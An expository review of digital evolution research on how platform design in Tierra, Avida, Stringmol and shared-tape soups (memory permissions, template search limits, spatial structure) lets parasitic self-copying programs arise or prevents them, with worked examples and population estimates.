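# How the design of digital evolution platforms allows or prevents parasites

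## Self-copying programs, their platforms and what counts as a parasite

In digital evolution research, small computer programs called digital organisms copy themselves, with occasional errors, inside a simulated computer and compete for its memory and processor time. The simulated computer is called the substrate, and it includes the instructions, the rules about memory, the scheduler that divides processor time among programs, and the rules by which programs die. Biologists use these systems to watch thousands of generations in minutes. Since the first successful experiments, around 1990, researchers have repeatedly found programs that live off others. On some platforms these parasites arise by themselves early in a run, but on others they exist only because an experimenter built them in. Much of this difference is due to the design of the substrate.

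In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991), the ecologist Thomas Ray described Tierra, a virtual computer whose programs all live in one block of memory, the "soup". Ray seeded it with one hand-written program, the ancestor. Parasites that ran their neighbours' copying code usually appeared within a few million executed instructions.

Christoph Adami, Charles Ofria and C. Titus Brown created Avida in 1993. *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks* (Fortuna, Zaman and colleagues, 2013) states that it became the most widely used digital system for studying evolution. Each program in Avida has its own virtual processor and memory, and can gain extra processor time by computing logic functions that the experimenter chooses.

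A shared-tape soup begins with no working replicator. In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) filled a pool with 131,072 random programs. In each round, they joined programs in random pairs, ran each pair as a single program that could overwrite itself, and split it in two again. Self-copying programs took over within 16,000 rounds in 40% of 1,000 runs of this experiment.

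### A program of eight lines

A digital organism is a list of instructions, its genome. A virtual CPU (a simulated processor) carries them out one at a time. It has an instruction pointer, which marks the instruction to run next, and a few registers, slots that each hold one number. Here is an imaginary program of eight instructions for a virtual CPU with three registers, A, B and C:

1. Put the address of this program's first instruction in A.
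2. Put the number 8, the program's length, in C.
3. Reserve C free cells of memory and put the address of the first one in B.
4. Call the nearest copy routine.
5. Give the new block its own virtual CPU, then go back to line 1.
6. (The copy routine starts here.) Copy the instruction at address A to address B.
7. Add one to A and to B, and take one from C.
8. If C is not yet zero, go back to line 6; otherwise return to the line after the call.

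The instruction pointer runs down to line 4, jumps to line 6, goes through the loop eight times and returns to line 5, after which there are two programs instead of one. Making a copy takes 29 steps, with five for lines 1 to 5 and three for each of the eight instructions copied.

Tierra's ancestor follows much the same plan but is longer, with 80 instructions. It needs 839 steps for its first copy and 813 for each one after that. An Avida program also reserves memory, loops over a copy instruction and divides, as *Evolvability tradeoffs in emergent digital replicators* (2015) describes. Its alphabet has 26 instructions.

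Lines 3 and 5 are short only because the virtual computer finds the free memory and starts the new processor. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) makes the general point that when programs copy themselves, the machinery that builds the offspring lies largely outside them, in the virtual machine's rules for memory, scheduling and division. The platform also affects how easily replicators arise by chance. *Does self-replication imply evolvability?* (2015) reports that they occur among random sequences in Avida's current instruction set, and that their density varies with the set in use.

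Shared-tape soups give programs the least help with copying. *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues, 2026) describes a soup that never copies programs itself. A copy appears only when the running code happens to write one program's bytes over its partner's.

### Selection when nobody keeps score

In a genetic algorithm, an outside program scores every candidate solution, keeps the best and copies them with changes. The candidates are inert data. Ray thought this kind of selection could never be as creative as natural selection, so he made the programs in Tierra copy themselves.

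Tierra selects programs through a shortage of memory rather than by scoring them. Its memory, called the soup, holds about 60,000 instructions. One ancestor fills it with about 375 descendants by the time the system has executed 400,000 instructions. Once memory is 80% full, a routine called the reaper begins to delete programs, usually the oldest and those that have made the most errors. From then on, each new program needs space freed by a deletion. At first, most programs reproduce once and are then deleted.

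The copying is slightly faulty. Tierra flips one bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, so roughly one in every 12 to 30 copies of an 80-instruction genome contains an error. Most errors that affect the program are harmful, but occasionally one lets it finish copying itself in fewer steps. That program leaves more offspring before the reaper removes it, and they inherit the shortcut.

Programs die differently in Avida, where a newborn replaces any program already in the cell it lands in. That cell is nearby, or random if the population is well-mixed (location doesn't affect which programs meet). Vostinar and colleagues (2021), in *Symbiosis in Digital Evolution*, a review of the field, call fitness in all such systems implicit, meaning that it is how well a program survives and reproduces in its environment. Experimenters can still favor some programs, as they do in Avida with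 bonus processor time, but the bonus only makes a program run faster, and the program must still copy itself. *Is information a selectable trait?* (2014) describes Avida runs as experiments much more than simulations, because the computer actually copies each genome line by line from one place in memory to another.

Implicit fitness matters for parasites because it doesn't limit how a program gets itself copied. When an experimenter rewards short programs, selection favors short programs, but under implicit fitness it favors whichever programs leave the most copies, even if they do so by using another program's code.

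### What the platform decides

Whether a program can live as a parasite depends on the virtual computer it runs on. Ray wrote in 1991, before reporting any results, that the operating system together with the instruction set "will determine the topology of possible ...". The operating system is the part of the virtual computer that allocates memory and processor time and controls how programs communicate. Ray's examples of interactions were those between predator and prey, parasite and host, and partners that both benefit.

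This claim is about what can happen, which makes it weaker than a claim about what will. *Fundamental constraints to the logic of living systems* (2024) offers a partly competing view. It notes that Tierra and other artificial ecosystems repeatedly produce the same classes of interaction that biologists know from nature, and suggests that both share one discrete set of possibilities. If so, the details of a platform might matter less than Ray thought. But Tierra let programs run one another's code from the start, and agreement among platforms that allow such contact is little evidence of what would happen on a platform that forbids it.

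Three permissions determine how one program can interact with another. Read permission lets it inspect and copy the other's instructions, execute permission lets it send its instruction pointer into the other's code and run it, and write permission lets it change that code. The three are independent, and Tierra makes each one a setting. The Tierra manual, Ray's *Tierra.doc 17-3-98 documentation for the Tierra Simulator* (1998), gives each combination a number from 0 to 7, adding 1 to forbid execution, 2 to forbid writing and 4 to forbid reading. The standard value for memory that belongs to another program is 2, so programs may read and run their neighbours' code but not overwrite it. A value of 7 would forbid all three.

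The permissions govern access, while programs compete for space and processor time. Ray compared processor time to the energy that organisms draw from the sun, and memory to the ground they grow on. *Tapes Together Strong* (Jha, Cicala and colleagues, 2026) made the energy comparison literal by giving every program in a shared-tape soup an energy budget. Each instruction uses one unit, and when two programs are paired, the one with more energy is more likely to run the next instruction.

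### Two kinds of parasite and a quarrel over the word

Suppose a copying error in the eight-line program turns the 8 in line 2 into a 5. The program now reserves five cells and copies only its first five lines. Its offspring has no copy routine and cannot reproduce on its own. But if the nearest copy routine belongs to a neighbour and the substrate allows the call, the five-line program runs the neighbour's lines 6 to 8, returns to its own line 5 and divides. Tierra's first parasite came from a similar error.

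Defined broadly enough to cover all these platforms, a parasite is a program that reproduces by using another program's code, processor time or energy, to that program's disadvantage. The five-line program is an informational parasite. It runs another program's code to do a job that its own genome no longer does, but it uses its own processor time for every step. Resource theft instead means taking processor time or energy that the substrate had allotted to another program. Avida's parasites do this by living inside a host and running on its processor cycles. In the soup of Jha and colleagues, a program does it by executing the instruction STEAL, which drains energy from its partner and gives the program 80% of that energy.

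Ray had already distinguished Tierra's parasites, which used other programs for information, from the "hyper-parasites" that appeared later in the same runs, which exploited parasites for energy. When a parasite called a hyper-parasite's code, the hyper-parasite seized the parasite's processor and made it copy the hyper-parasite's genome.

Researchers disagree about whether the first group should be called parasites. Ray called them "obligate commensal parasites", an odd phrase because a commensal in biology benefits without harming its partner. The hosts lost no processor time or code, and suffered only because the parasites competed with them effectively. Vostinar and colleagues conclude that Tierra's parasites did their hosts no direct harm and could count as brood parasites. A cuckoo does not feed on the bird whose nest it uses, but that bird fails to raise its own brood. Similarly, a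 host in Tierra loses an offspring for which the soup has no room. Vostinar and colleagues credit Avida with adding "true parasitism". Fortuna and colleagues call Tierra's parasites "cheaters" instead.

The objection is partly right. In a soup with spare memory, the five-line program would not harm its neighbour, and in a full soup any fast rival crowds out slower ones, parasite or not. But unlike an ordinary rival, the five-line program depends on its neighbour's code to reproduce. Ray found that when hosts became scarce, most parasites could no longer reach a copy routine and died off without reproducing, after which the hosts recovered. An ordinary rival would have gone on to displace the hosts. Since the soup is nearly always full, the copies that a parasite makes with its host's code also take up room that the host's offspring need. It seems reasonable to count that as harm, though milder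 than theft.

Jha and colleagues use yet another definition, calling a program parasitic if it executes STEAL while replicating and cooperative if it does not. But all programs in their soup reproduce by overwriting their partner, which does much more harm than Tierra's first parasites did to their hosts. They acknowledge this and say that "cooperative" does not mean harmless. They report that evolution suppresses stealing, but this finding applies only to the theft of energy.

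### Route and profit

Parasites can evolve unaided only if two conditions hold. The substrate must let one program reach something useful that belongs to another, and a program that does so must reproduce faster than it would otherwise.

The five-line program takes 20 steps to make a copy (five for its own lines and three for each of the five instructions copied), while its host takes 29. It also needs only five cells of memory, compared with the host's eight. But it depends on the call in line 4, which the substrate can block by refusing execute permission, by limiting the call's search to a short stretch of memory, or by giving each program a separate memory with no neighbour to find. If the call is blocked, the program cannot reproduce, even though its advantage in steps and memory is unchanged.

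Conversely, a platform can make theft easy but of little benefit. In the soup of Jha and colleagues, any program can take its partner's energy with a single instruction, but evolved programs mostly don't, because theft destroys energy that both partners need to run.

Where both conditions hold, parasites can appear very quickly. Hickinbotham, Stepney and Hogeweg (2021), in *Nothing in evolution makes sense except in the light of parasitism*, started with a replicator designed by hand to copy other replicators, so the route was part of the design. Short parasites arose almost at once and had an advantage because shorter strings take less time to copy.

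*Inevitability of the emergence and persistence of genetic parasites* (2017) argues that parasite-free states are evolutionarily unstable and can last only for a time, both in simple replicators and in organisms with advanced defences. If this were true of every substrate, platform design could at most delay parasites. But a defence carried in an organism's genome can decay by mutation, and keeping it may reduce the organism's fitness. A memory rule in a virtual computer is part of the platform rather than any program's genome, so it does not mutate, and no program can gain by giving it up. Avida ran for some eighteen years before its developers added support for parasites in 2011, which is consistent with the idea that a platform can maintain a parasite-free state that no population could maintain by itself.

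A run without parasites is harder to interpret than a run with them. The platform may make parasitism impossible, parasitism may bring no advantage, or the necessary mutation may be too unlikely to occur in the time allowed. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues met a similar problem with replicators themselves. In SUBLEQ, a minimal programming language, people have written self-copying programs by hand, but none has arisen from random code, and the shortest hand-written ones are much longer than the replicators in the other languages tried. In the eight-line program, one wrong digit is enough to make a parasite. A substrate in which the same change took ten simultaneous errors could allow parasites and still run for a very long time without producing one.

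## Permission to read and run a neighbour's code

In Tierra, flipping one bit can turn a program that copies itself without help into a parasite, mainly because programs may, by default, read and run their neighbours' code, though not overwrite it. Ray called this a "semi-permeable membrane", by analogy with the membrane around a living cell.

The write protection was a response to earlier simulations modelled on Core War, a game in which programs fight inside a shared memory. Structures in those simulations destroyed one another on contact, and Ray thought that digital organisms needed some protection from this to keep their genomes intact.

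A program can hold exclusive write permission for at most two blocks, the one it was born in and one it has reserved for its offspring. When it divides, it loses write permission for the second block, and the offspring gets its own instruction pointer. Permission to read and run code doesn't need to be transferred, because every program has it everywhere.

A dead neighbour's code works as well as a living one's until another program takes over the space. The reaper frees a dead program's memory but leaves the instructions in place, and any program may read, run or overwrite free memory.

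### How the ancestor copies itself

Ray wrote the ancestor to debug the simulator and gave it no abilities beyond copying itself. Its 80 instructions, numbered 0 to 79, fall into four parts.

| Instructions | Part | Job |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 22 | Self-examination | Find the program's beginning and end and calculate its length |
| 23 to 39 | Reproduction loop | Reserve memory, call the copy procedure, divide, start again |
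| 40 to 74 | Copy procedure | Copy the genome, one instruction at a time |
| 75 to 79 | End marker | Mark where the program stops |

More than half of the ancestor's genome, 48 instructions, consists of the "no-operation" instructions NOP-0 and NOP-1, which do nothing when they run but serve as labels. In most machine languages, a jump contains the numeric address of its target. In Tierra, a short pattern of 0s and 1s, called a template, follows the jump, and the virtual computer looks for the nearest place in the soup with the complementary pattern, in which the 0s and 1s are swapped. Ray borrowed the idea from proteins, which bind through matching surfaces and don't need each other's coordinates. The ancestor has six four-digit labels and six complementary patterns that search for them.

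To replicate, the ancestor first measures its length. It searches backward for 1111, the label at its beginning, and forward for 1110, the label at its end, and subtracts one address from the other to get 80. It then requests 80 free cells from the operating system and calls its copy procedure by searching for the label 1100. The call saves a return address on the stack, a small store inside the virtual CPU.

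The copy procedure uses two addresses and a count held in registers, like the routine in the eight-line program. When the count reaches zero, the instruction pointer returns to the reproduction loop. The divide instruction there gives the new program a virtual CPU. The parent then jumps back to reserve memory for its next offspring, without measuring itself again.

### From 80 instructions to 45

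The label of the copy procedure, 1100, and the end label, 1110, differ in a single digit. Instruction 42 is that digit. If an error flips its lowest bit, NOP-0 becomes NOP-1 and the program has two labels that read 1110, one at its end and one in the middle. The consequences follow step by step:

1. The mutant, still 80 instructions long, searches forward for its end and stops at the first 1110, which now lies at instructions 40 to 43.
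2. The search returns the address just after the label, 44. The program adds one, as the ancestor does to include a spacer instruction at its end, and so measures its length as 45.
3. It reserves 45 cells for its offspring, which receives only instructions 0 to 44.
4. The offspring has the self-examination and the reproduction loop, but only the first five cells of the copy procedure. Tierra names it 0045aaa, with the number giving its length and the letters its order of appearance among programs of that length.
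5. When 0045aaa tries to reproduce, it calls the label 1100, which its own genome does not contain. The search continues beyond its own block, and if an ancestor is close enough, it finds the ancestor's copy procedure.
6. The parasite's instruction pointer enters the ancestor's code, copies the parasite's 45 instructions, and returns to the parasite, which divides.

The listing of the ancestor in the Tierra manual by Ray, Hart and colleagues implies that the mutant parent also needs a neighbour's code to make even the first 0045aaa. The flipped bit destroys the parent's only 1100 label, so the parent can no longer find its own copy procedure, even though it still carries a complete one.

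When a parasite's virtual CPU runs a host's copy procedure, the procedure copies the parasite and not the host, because it takes the addresses and the length from that CPU's registers.

Ray and colleagues reproduce a display from Tierra's debugger that shows a parasite partway through copying itself with another program's code. The parasite, a 0045aaa, begins at address 12,595, but its instruction pointer is at 12,572, 23 cells before its own first instruction and inside the other program. The registers show it copying from its own genome into a block that starts at 30,199, with seven instructions left to copy. The return address on its stack is 12,628, which is 33 cells after the parasite's start and holds its own divide instruction.

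### Alone and in company

Ray tested 0045aaa in soups whose inhabitants he chose, and it could not reproduce alone. Under the rules in the manual by Ray and colleagues, its call finds no match, so the virtual computer sets an error flag and moves on to the divide instruction. The division also fails, because a program may divide only after copying enough instructions into the offspring's block (70% of the required length, by default). The program then jumps back and requests memory that it already holds, which is another error. It repeats this cycle, and the errors move it closer to the front of the reaper's queue.

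Ray put one 0045aaa in a soup with an ancestor on either side, and the two populations settled into a stable cycle in which both survived indefinitely.

Ray also repeated the test with 0079aab, an evolved host of 79 instructions. The parasite reproduced a little at first, then quickly disappeared. The memory rules were the same in both tests, so the difference must lie in the host's genome. In freely evolving soups, 79-instruction programs sometimes dominated for long periods, while parasites kept appearing and failing to spread. Ray gave no mechanism for this resistance.

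Occasionally a parasite overcame a host's resistance. Parasite 0051aao could coexist with 0079aab, although 14 other parasites of the same length could not. It was a direct descendant of 0045aaa, with seven new instructions in place of one old one. Execute permission therefore makes this kind of parasite possible but does not guarantee that it succeeds against every host.

Ray set the mutation rate to zero to keep evolution from interfering with ecological tests. When parasites were present, genomes still changed, because the parasites' copying errors moved pieces of code between programs. Ray had to add a rule that offspring must match their parents. He had not worked out what caused the errors, but suspected that parasites could not distinguish living code from dead code or from half-finished offspring. If he was right, permission to read and run a neighbour's code not only lets parasites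 reproduce but also leads them to create new genomes.

### How long the first parasite takes

A sample log in the manual records a run that Ray and colleagues started with a single ancestor. Between the fourth and fifth million instructions, the system saved a parasite named 0045aaa, which by then had 14 living adults. Tierra gives the letters "aaa" to the first genotype of each length, so this parasite may not have been identical to Ray's original one.

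The timing is about what one would expect by chance. In that run, copying errors affected roughly one in 630 instructions, a higher rate than in Ray's first experiments. Each error flips one of an instruction's five bits at random. The chance that a given copy contains the crucial flip is therefore about

1/630 × 1/5 = 1/3,150.

The log records 3,644 births in the first four million instructions. At one copy per birth, copying errors alone should have produced the flip about once in that time. Tierra also flips bits at random throughout the soup, which makes the flip somewhat more likely.

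This estimate covers only one route to parasitism, and there may be others, but it shows that the first parasite did not need a rare accident. With several hundred programs copying themselves continuously, a change that requires one particular bit to flip takes only a few generations to appear. By the same arithmetic, a change that requires two particular bits to flip in the same copy would occur about once in ten million births, if the errors were independent.

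### Why one error was enough

In Tierra, a program that has lost its copy routine can still reproduce by running a neighbour's. Its call instruction searches for a pattern rather than going to a numeric address, and the search continues past the edge of the program's own block. Most neighbours in a young soup have the missing routine under the same label, because all the programs descend from the same ancestor. On most computers, the program would stop reproducing, since a call to a fixed address would reach a working copy routine only by luck.

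Ray's choice of labels also mattered. Of the five possible bit flips in a no-operation instruction, four destroy the label by turning it into another kind of instruction, and only one changes it into a different label. The parasite could arise from a single flip because the labels Ray happened to give the copy procedure and the end of the program differed by one digit.

Even then, the program could use a neighbour's copy procedure only because it had lost the label along with the routine. The copy procedure contains a loop with the label 1010, which is also one digit away from 1110. If an error flipped that digit, at instruction 48, the program would measure its length as 52, and its offspring would lose most of the loop but keep the label 1100 at the start of the copy procedure. When the offspring called the procedure, it would find its own label first, copy one instruction, and then run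 off the end of its own code instead of using a neighbour's procedure.

Finally, like the five-line program, the parasite gains from having less to copy. Ray (1996) reported in *parasites* that such parasites could replicate almost twice as fast as their hosts. 0045aaa avoids copying 35 of 80 instructions. So the deletion that would be fatal in isolation is an improvement when a host is nearby, and selection can favour it from the first generation.

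How near the host must be depends on the search limit, which Ray generally set at 200 to 400 instructions.

### Two programs that need each other

Permission to run a neighbour's code can lead to cooperation instead of exploitation. Ray cut the ancestor by hand into two overlapping programs, both of which kept the self-examination. The 46-instruction program also kept the reproduction loop but had no copy procedure, while the 64-instruction program kept the copy procedure but had no reproduction loop. Neither could reproduce alone, but together they both reproduced and formed a stable partnership.

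The smaller program calls the copy procedure of the larger one, just as the parasite 0045aaa calls its host's. The larger program measures itself and then jumps into the reproduction loop of the smaller one, which reserves the memory and carries out the division. Each program therefore runs the other's code on its own virtual CPU.

The 46-instruction program is nearly identical to 0045aaa. Both can measure themselves, reserve memory and divide, but neither has a working copy procedure. Such a program is a parasite beside the ancestor, which gets nothing from it, but a partner beside the 64-instruction program, because it supplies a part that program lacks. The memory rule is the same in both cases, so whether the program is a parasite or a partner depends on what its neighbour needs.

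This test is good evidence of what Tierra allows, but weak evidence of what evolution would produce there. Ray did not know whether such pairs ever arose without help. To evolve from the ancestor, the larger program would have to lose its own reproduction loop while suitable neighbours were common.

Ray saw a related kind of cooperation evolve late in some runs, among programs of 61 instructions that could reproduce only in groups. They needed each other because a jump in each program had to land in the tail of a similar program next to it. These programs had evolved from hyper-parasites, which seize the processors of parasites, and they too depended on being able to run a neighbour's code.

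### The settings that would test the rule

Running Tierra again without permission to execute other programs' code would test whether parasites depend on it. Users can set permissions separately for a program's own memory, other programs' memory and free memory.

Ray and colleagues distributed Tierra with only write protection built in, so a user who wants to forbid reading or execution must edit a configuration file and recompile the simulator before changing these settings. They left out the other checks to save processor time, and described write protection as "the only one likely to be used". They seem to have been right. No published run with read or execute protection switched on has come to light, so a direct test of how these protections affect parasites is missing.

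Other experiments changed the programs but left the shared memory in place. Thearling and Ray (1994), in *Evolving Multi-cellular Artificial Life*, gave each program up to 16 virtual CPUs, so that several could share the copying of one genome. They wrote a new ancestor that used two CPUs, and saw the same parasitism as in the original runs. They then added four more instructions and wrote another ancestor, which was 82 instructions long. Parasites did well in that run until about 150 million clock cycles, by which time most programs had become resistant.

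These runs make it unlikely that parasitism was a peculiarity of the 80-instruction ancestor. But they are not fully independent evidence, because Thearling and Ray modelled both new ancestors closely on the old one. The parasites that Ray and colleagues supplied for two later instruction sets are not fully independent either, because they made them by hand from the ancestors for each set. These parasites are evidence that one can be written for those sets, but not that one will evolve. None of this work shows what happens when programs cannot run each other's code.

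The missing experiment probably matters little for 0045aaa itself. Every step of its reproduction is known, and one of them is running the host's copy procedure. Without that step, it could not reproduce even beside a living host, just as it cannot reproduce alone.

Read protection alone would probably not have the same effect. The parasite, 0045aaa, uses the host's code to copy its own genome and never copies anything from the host. The manual lists read protection as a reason a copy instruction can fail, but not as a reason a template search can fail. If that list is complete, the parasite could still find and run the host's copy procedure.

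The standard setting lets programs execute code in free memory, and the reaper does not erase the memory it frees. If programs were forbidden only to execute code in memory owned by other programs, a parasite might still survive by running the code of dead hosts, at least until new programs overwrote it. A proper test would also have to forbid execution in free memory.

It is much harder to predict what would evolve instead. If programs could still read their neighbours' code, a program without a copy procedure could not take one from a neighbour, because it would have no way to copy it. But a program that could already copy itself might evolve to include useful pieces of other genomes in its offspring. That would exploit a neighbour's code without running it, though it is unclear whether it would harm the neighbour enough to count as parasitism. Evolving this ability would also probably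 take more than one flipped bit.

The comparison would be fairly easy to make. One set of runs would use the standard settings, and the other would stop programs from executing code in other programs' memory or in free memory. Both sets would use the same ancestor and mutation rates. Tierra can already record which genotypes run other programs' instructions and which copy instructions from others, so the experimenter would not have to identify parasites by reading their genomes.

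## How far a program can search, and who lives nearby

A parasite that is allowed to run a neighbour's code still has to find it. In Tierra, the parasite 0045aaa does this by searching for a pattern within a limited stretch of memory. Ray could have designed either the search method or its range differently.

### Numbers and patterns

Core War programs refer to code by numeric address, as programs in most machine languages do. According to Corewar Docs, an online guide to the game, these addresses are relative, meaning they count cells from the running instruction. A jump to address 5 goes five cells forward, whatever that cell contains. The memory is a ring of 8,000 cells by default, so a count that passes the last cell continues from the first.

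A program with relative addresses works anywhere in memory, and so does an exact copy. But suppose line 4 of the eight-line program read "call the instruction two cells further on" instead of "call the nearest copy routine". In the five-line mutant, this call would point to the first cell past the mutant's end. A neighbour's copy routine starts at the neighbour's sixth line, so it could start in that cell only if the neighbour began in the same cell as the mutant, and two living programs cannot overlap. The mutant could reproduce only if its parent had happened to write it over the first five lines of a dead program and left the other three intact.

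With a template, the same mutant can use any copy routine within reach, on either side.

Ray chose templates to make his programs better able to evolve. He thought this required a small instruction set, and numeric addresses make the set enormous. Redcode, the language of Core War, has about ten kinds of instruction, but most include one or two numbers, so counting every combination gives about 10^11 instructions. Tierra has 32, each five bits long. Its programs build the numbers they need in a register by flipping the lowest bit and shifting the bits left.

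Core War does not show that numeric addresses prevent parasites. *Symbiosis in Digital Evolution* reports no known case of a self-copying Core War program living in symbiosis with another, but those programs copied themselves perfectly and so could not evolve. A program with numeric addresses could also, in principle, search memory for a useful routine. It would need extra code to do this, whereas Tierra's virtual computer does the searching for every program.

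### The search limit and the density of hosts

Ray's usual search limit of 200 to 400 instructions is two and a half to five times the length of the ancestor. Corewar Docs' *Match Settings* describes optional limits for numeric addresses too, which restrict how far away an instruction may read or write. A number that exceeds the limit wraps round to a closer cell, whereas a failed search in Tierra finds no address.

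A simple approximation shows how the limit affects a parasite. Suppose that *N* hosts lie at random positions in a soup of *S* instructions, and that a parasite can search *L* instructions in each direction. Its search covers 2*L* instructions, so on average 2*LN*/*S* hosts are within reach. The chance that there is at least one is about

1 − exp(−2*LN*/*S*).

For a soup of 60,000 instructions, this gives:

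| Hosts in the soup | Limit of 200 | Limit of 400 | Limit of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 375 | 92% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 100 | 49% | 74% | over 99.9% |
| 40 | 23% | 41% | over 99.9% |
| 10 | 6% | 12% | 96% |

Even the shortest search limit barely hinders a parasite when the soup is full and holds 375 hosts, but when only 40 hosts are left, the same limit leaves about three-quarters of parasites without a host in reach.

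The real chances are probably somewhat higher, because programs in a full soup lie side by side rather than at random. If 375 hosts were evenly spaced, there would be one every 160 cells, and a search of 200 cells each way would always succeed. Parasites can also use the code that dead hosts leave behind. But clustered hosts leave wide gaps where a parasite finds nothing.

Later versions of Tierra adjust the search limit automatically. According to the manual for Tierra (1998), the default limit is five times the average length of the adult programs, and the system updates it every million instructions. In a soup of 80-instruction ancestors, the limit is 400. If half of the adults were 45-instruction parasites, the average length would fall to 62.5 and the limit to about 312. As parasites multiply, they therefore reduce how far they can search, though not by much.

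### Why host and parasite numbers rise and fall

Ray compared the population cycles of 0045aaa and its hosts to the Lotka-Volterra equations, which describe how predators multiply when prey is plentiful and starve when it is scarce.

The approximation above also gives a rough estimate of when the parasites stop reproducing faster than the hosts. A parasite that can reach a host replicates almost twice as fast as the host, so the two groups reproduce at about the same rate when only about half of the parasites can reach one. With a limit of 200, this happens at about 100 hosts, and with a limit of 400, at about 50. Failed calls also move the parasites closer to deletion. As they die, the hosts recover and the cycle begins again.

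With a limit of 10,000, the same estimate gives two hosts. Parasites could then nearly wipe out their hosts before running short of them, and a few chance deaths might end both populations. A higher search limit would therefore help each parasite but could drive parasites as a group extinct. Ray used a limit of 10,000 in his longest runs, of up to 2.86 billion instructions, to leave room for larger programs to evolve. But he also changed how the system allotted processor time, so we can't tell from these runs what effect the search limit had.

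Cycles alone are not evidence of parasitism, because Ray found that hosts of 79 and 80 instructions also settled into a stable cycle when he put them together without parasites. His explanation of the host-parasite cycle depends on the failed calls, a known mechanism that links parasite deaths to the scarcity of hosts.

Parasites can also affect which hosts survive. Ray started a soup with hosts of 20 different lengths and turned mutation off. After 30 million instructions, only the eight shortest kinds remained. When he repeated the run with the parasite 0045aaa added, 16 kinds remained, including the parasite. Ray suggested that the parasite acted as a "keystone" species, one whose presence keeps a few strong competitors from driving out the rest. He reported only one run with the parasite and one without, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

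Resistant hosts also change which organisms live near a parasite. Captions to images on the Tierra website describe a soup in which parasites had become very common and ordinary hosts rare. As immune hosts spread, they pushed the parasites into one end of memory, and the parasites were soon close to extinction. This is probably because immune hosts take up space without providing a copy routine that parasites can use, which leaves fewer susceptible hosts within reach. The website's *immunity* page reports that parasites generally return once they have overcome the hosts' defences.

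Distance also matters to programs that cooperate, such as the 61-instruction programs that jumped into a neighbour's tail. The Tierra manual describes a rival kind of the same length that searched for a pattern found only where one program's tail touched the next one's head, so the two had to be exactly adjacent. The programs that jumped into a neighbour's tail could tolerate a gap, and they prevailed.

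### Molecules that copy whatever they bind

Stringmol replaces exact templates with loose matching. It is a simulated chemistry whose molecules are short programs, or strings. Stepney and Hickinbotham (2021), in *What is a Parasite?*, describe how a reaction works:

1. Two strings meet, and the system looks for the stretches of code that match best. Any part of one string may bind to any part of the other.
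2. The better the match, the more likely the strings are to bind.
3. The string with less code in front of the binding site becomes the first partner. If the two are equal in this respect, the system chooses at random.
4. The first partner's code starts to run from the end of the binding site, one instruction at a time.
5. If the reaction makes a new string, the system puts it in a free place beside the first partner. If there is no free place, the new string is lost.

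Stringmol's original, hand-written string copies its partner, whatever that partner contains. A mutant can therefore lose its copying code and still reproduce, as long as it keeps a stretch of code that binds well. In Tierra, one wrong digit in a template prevents a match, but in Stringmol a single change may only make binding a little less likely, so hosts and parasites can gradually become more or less likely to bind to each other.

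Stepney and Hickinbotham point out that this makes it hard to label a string as a parasite, because a string that exploits one partner may copy another. They therefore classify reactions and networks of reactions instead of individual strings. Ray's 46-instruction program raised the same difficulty because it was a parasite or a partner depending on its neighbour.

### Waves of hosts and parasites

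In the early Stringmol experiments, any two strings could meet. *Co-evolution of replicators and their parasites* (Spirov, 2023), a review of the field, reports that fast-copying parasites soon drove all the strings, including themselves, to extinction.

Hickinbotham and colleagues moved the strings onto a grid for their 2021 experiments. Each string could react only with strings in the eight cells around it, and new strings appeared in those cells too. According to Spirov, short parasites still arose almost at once, and many runs ended early in extinction. But if a run lasted long enough, the strings formed moving waves. Replicators spread into empty cells at the front of a wave, and parasites followed and consumed them. The parasites then died out for lack of hosts, which left empty cells for replicators to fill again.

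In the runs that survived, replicators evolved several defences. They became shorter, which made them faster to copy. They also evolved a way to slow copying, which reduced the parasites' speed advantage. Eventually they evolved ways to distinguish copies of themselves from parasites. Some replicators suppressed parasites so well that parasites became rare. The defences were then no longer useful, so the replicators lost them and became simpler, until new parasites appeared.

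Those new parasites kept arising from mutated replicators, not from older lines of parasites. So the grid did not stop parasites from arising, but it gave the replicators enough time to evolve defences.

In *Parasites Sustain and Enhance RNA-Like Replicators through Spatial Self-Organisation*, Colizzi and Hogeweg (2016) studied the same kind of wave in a simpler model. Their replicators are points on a grid rather than programs, and each has a number for how readily it binds and copies a neighbour. Parasites never copy anything, but replicators bind them more readily than they bind other replicators.

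Even without outright parasites, the binding rate fell until it was barely high enough for the population to survive. A replicator that spends less time copying others is more often free to be copied itself, so selection favours a lower binding rate. When Colizzi and Hogeweg mixed this population, so that replicators no longer stayed near their relatives, it died out.

Adding parasites had the opposite effect from the one they expected. The result depended on how much more readily replicators bound a parasite than another replicator:

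| Parasite's advantage in binding | What happened |
|---|---|
| None | Parasites died out |
| 10% to 40% | Small, irregular waves formed, and replicators evolved moderate binding rates |
| 50% to 60% | Either of the neighbouring outcomes, depending on the starting conditions |
| 70% or more | Large, stable waves formed, and binding rates rose to the maximum |

Strong parasites therefore produced better replicators. The parasites cleared large areas behind them, and the replicators that copied fastest filled those areas first. Stronger parasites were also less numerous. However, the large waves needed a large grid, and Colizzi and Hogeweg showed them on one with over four million cells.

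To check that empty space was the cause, they removed the parasites and cleared parts of the grid themselves. They emptied four squares of 200 by 200 cells every 50 units of time, and binding rates rose just as they had with strong parasites. When they emptied 16 squares of 100 by 100 cells instead, the population split in two. One group became better at copying, while the other copied less and less and lived off the first. Both tests cleared the same total area, about 15% of the grid, so the difference in outcome must come from the size and number of the gaps.

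### When distance protects the hosts

These results don't apply directly to Tierra, because parasites there affect their hosts differently. A Stringmol replicator cannot do anything else while it copies a parasite, but a Tierra host loses no processor time when a parasite runs the host's code, and can go on copying itself. This probably explains why Ray's hosts survived without waves, while Stringmol's replicators died out when any two strings could meet.

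There is fairly strong evidence that spatial structure can protect replicators from parasites when the replicators do the copying themselves. Takeuchi, Hogeweg and Koonin (2011), in *On the Origin of DNA Genomes*, note that parasites can drive a well-mixed population to extinction and that spatial structure can prevent this. Szostak, Synak and colleagues (2017), in *Simulating the origins of life*, also found that replicators and parasites could coexist in space, but their model builds on earlier work by Takeuchi and Hogeweg, so it is not fully independent.

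Hosts and parasites can also coexist stably without spatial structure, in a well-mixed population, according to a mathematical analysis by Berezovskaya and colleagues (2018) that Spirov describes. This works if the parasites' reproduction depends only on how many hosts are available, and not on how much room the environment has.

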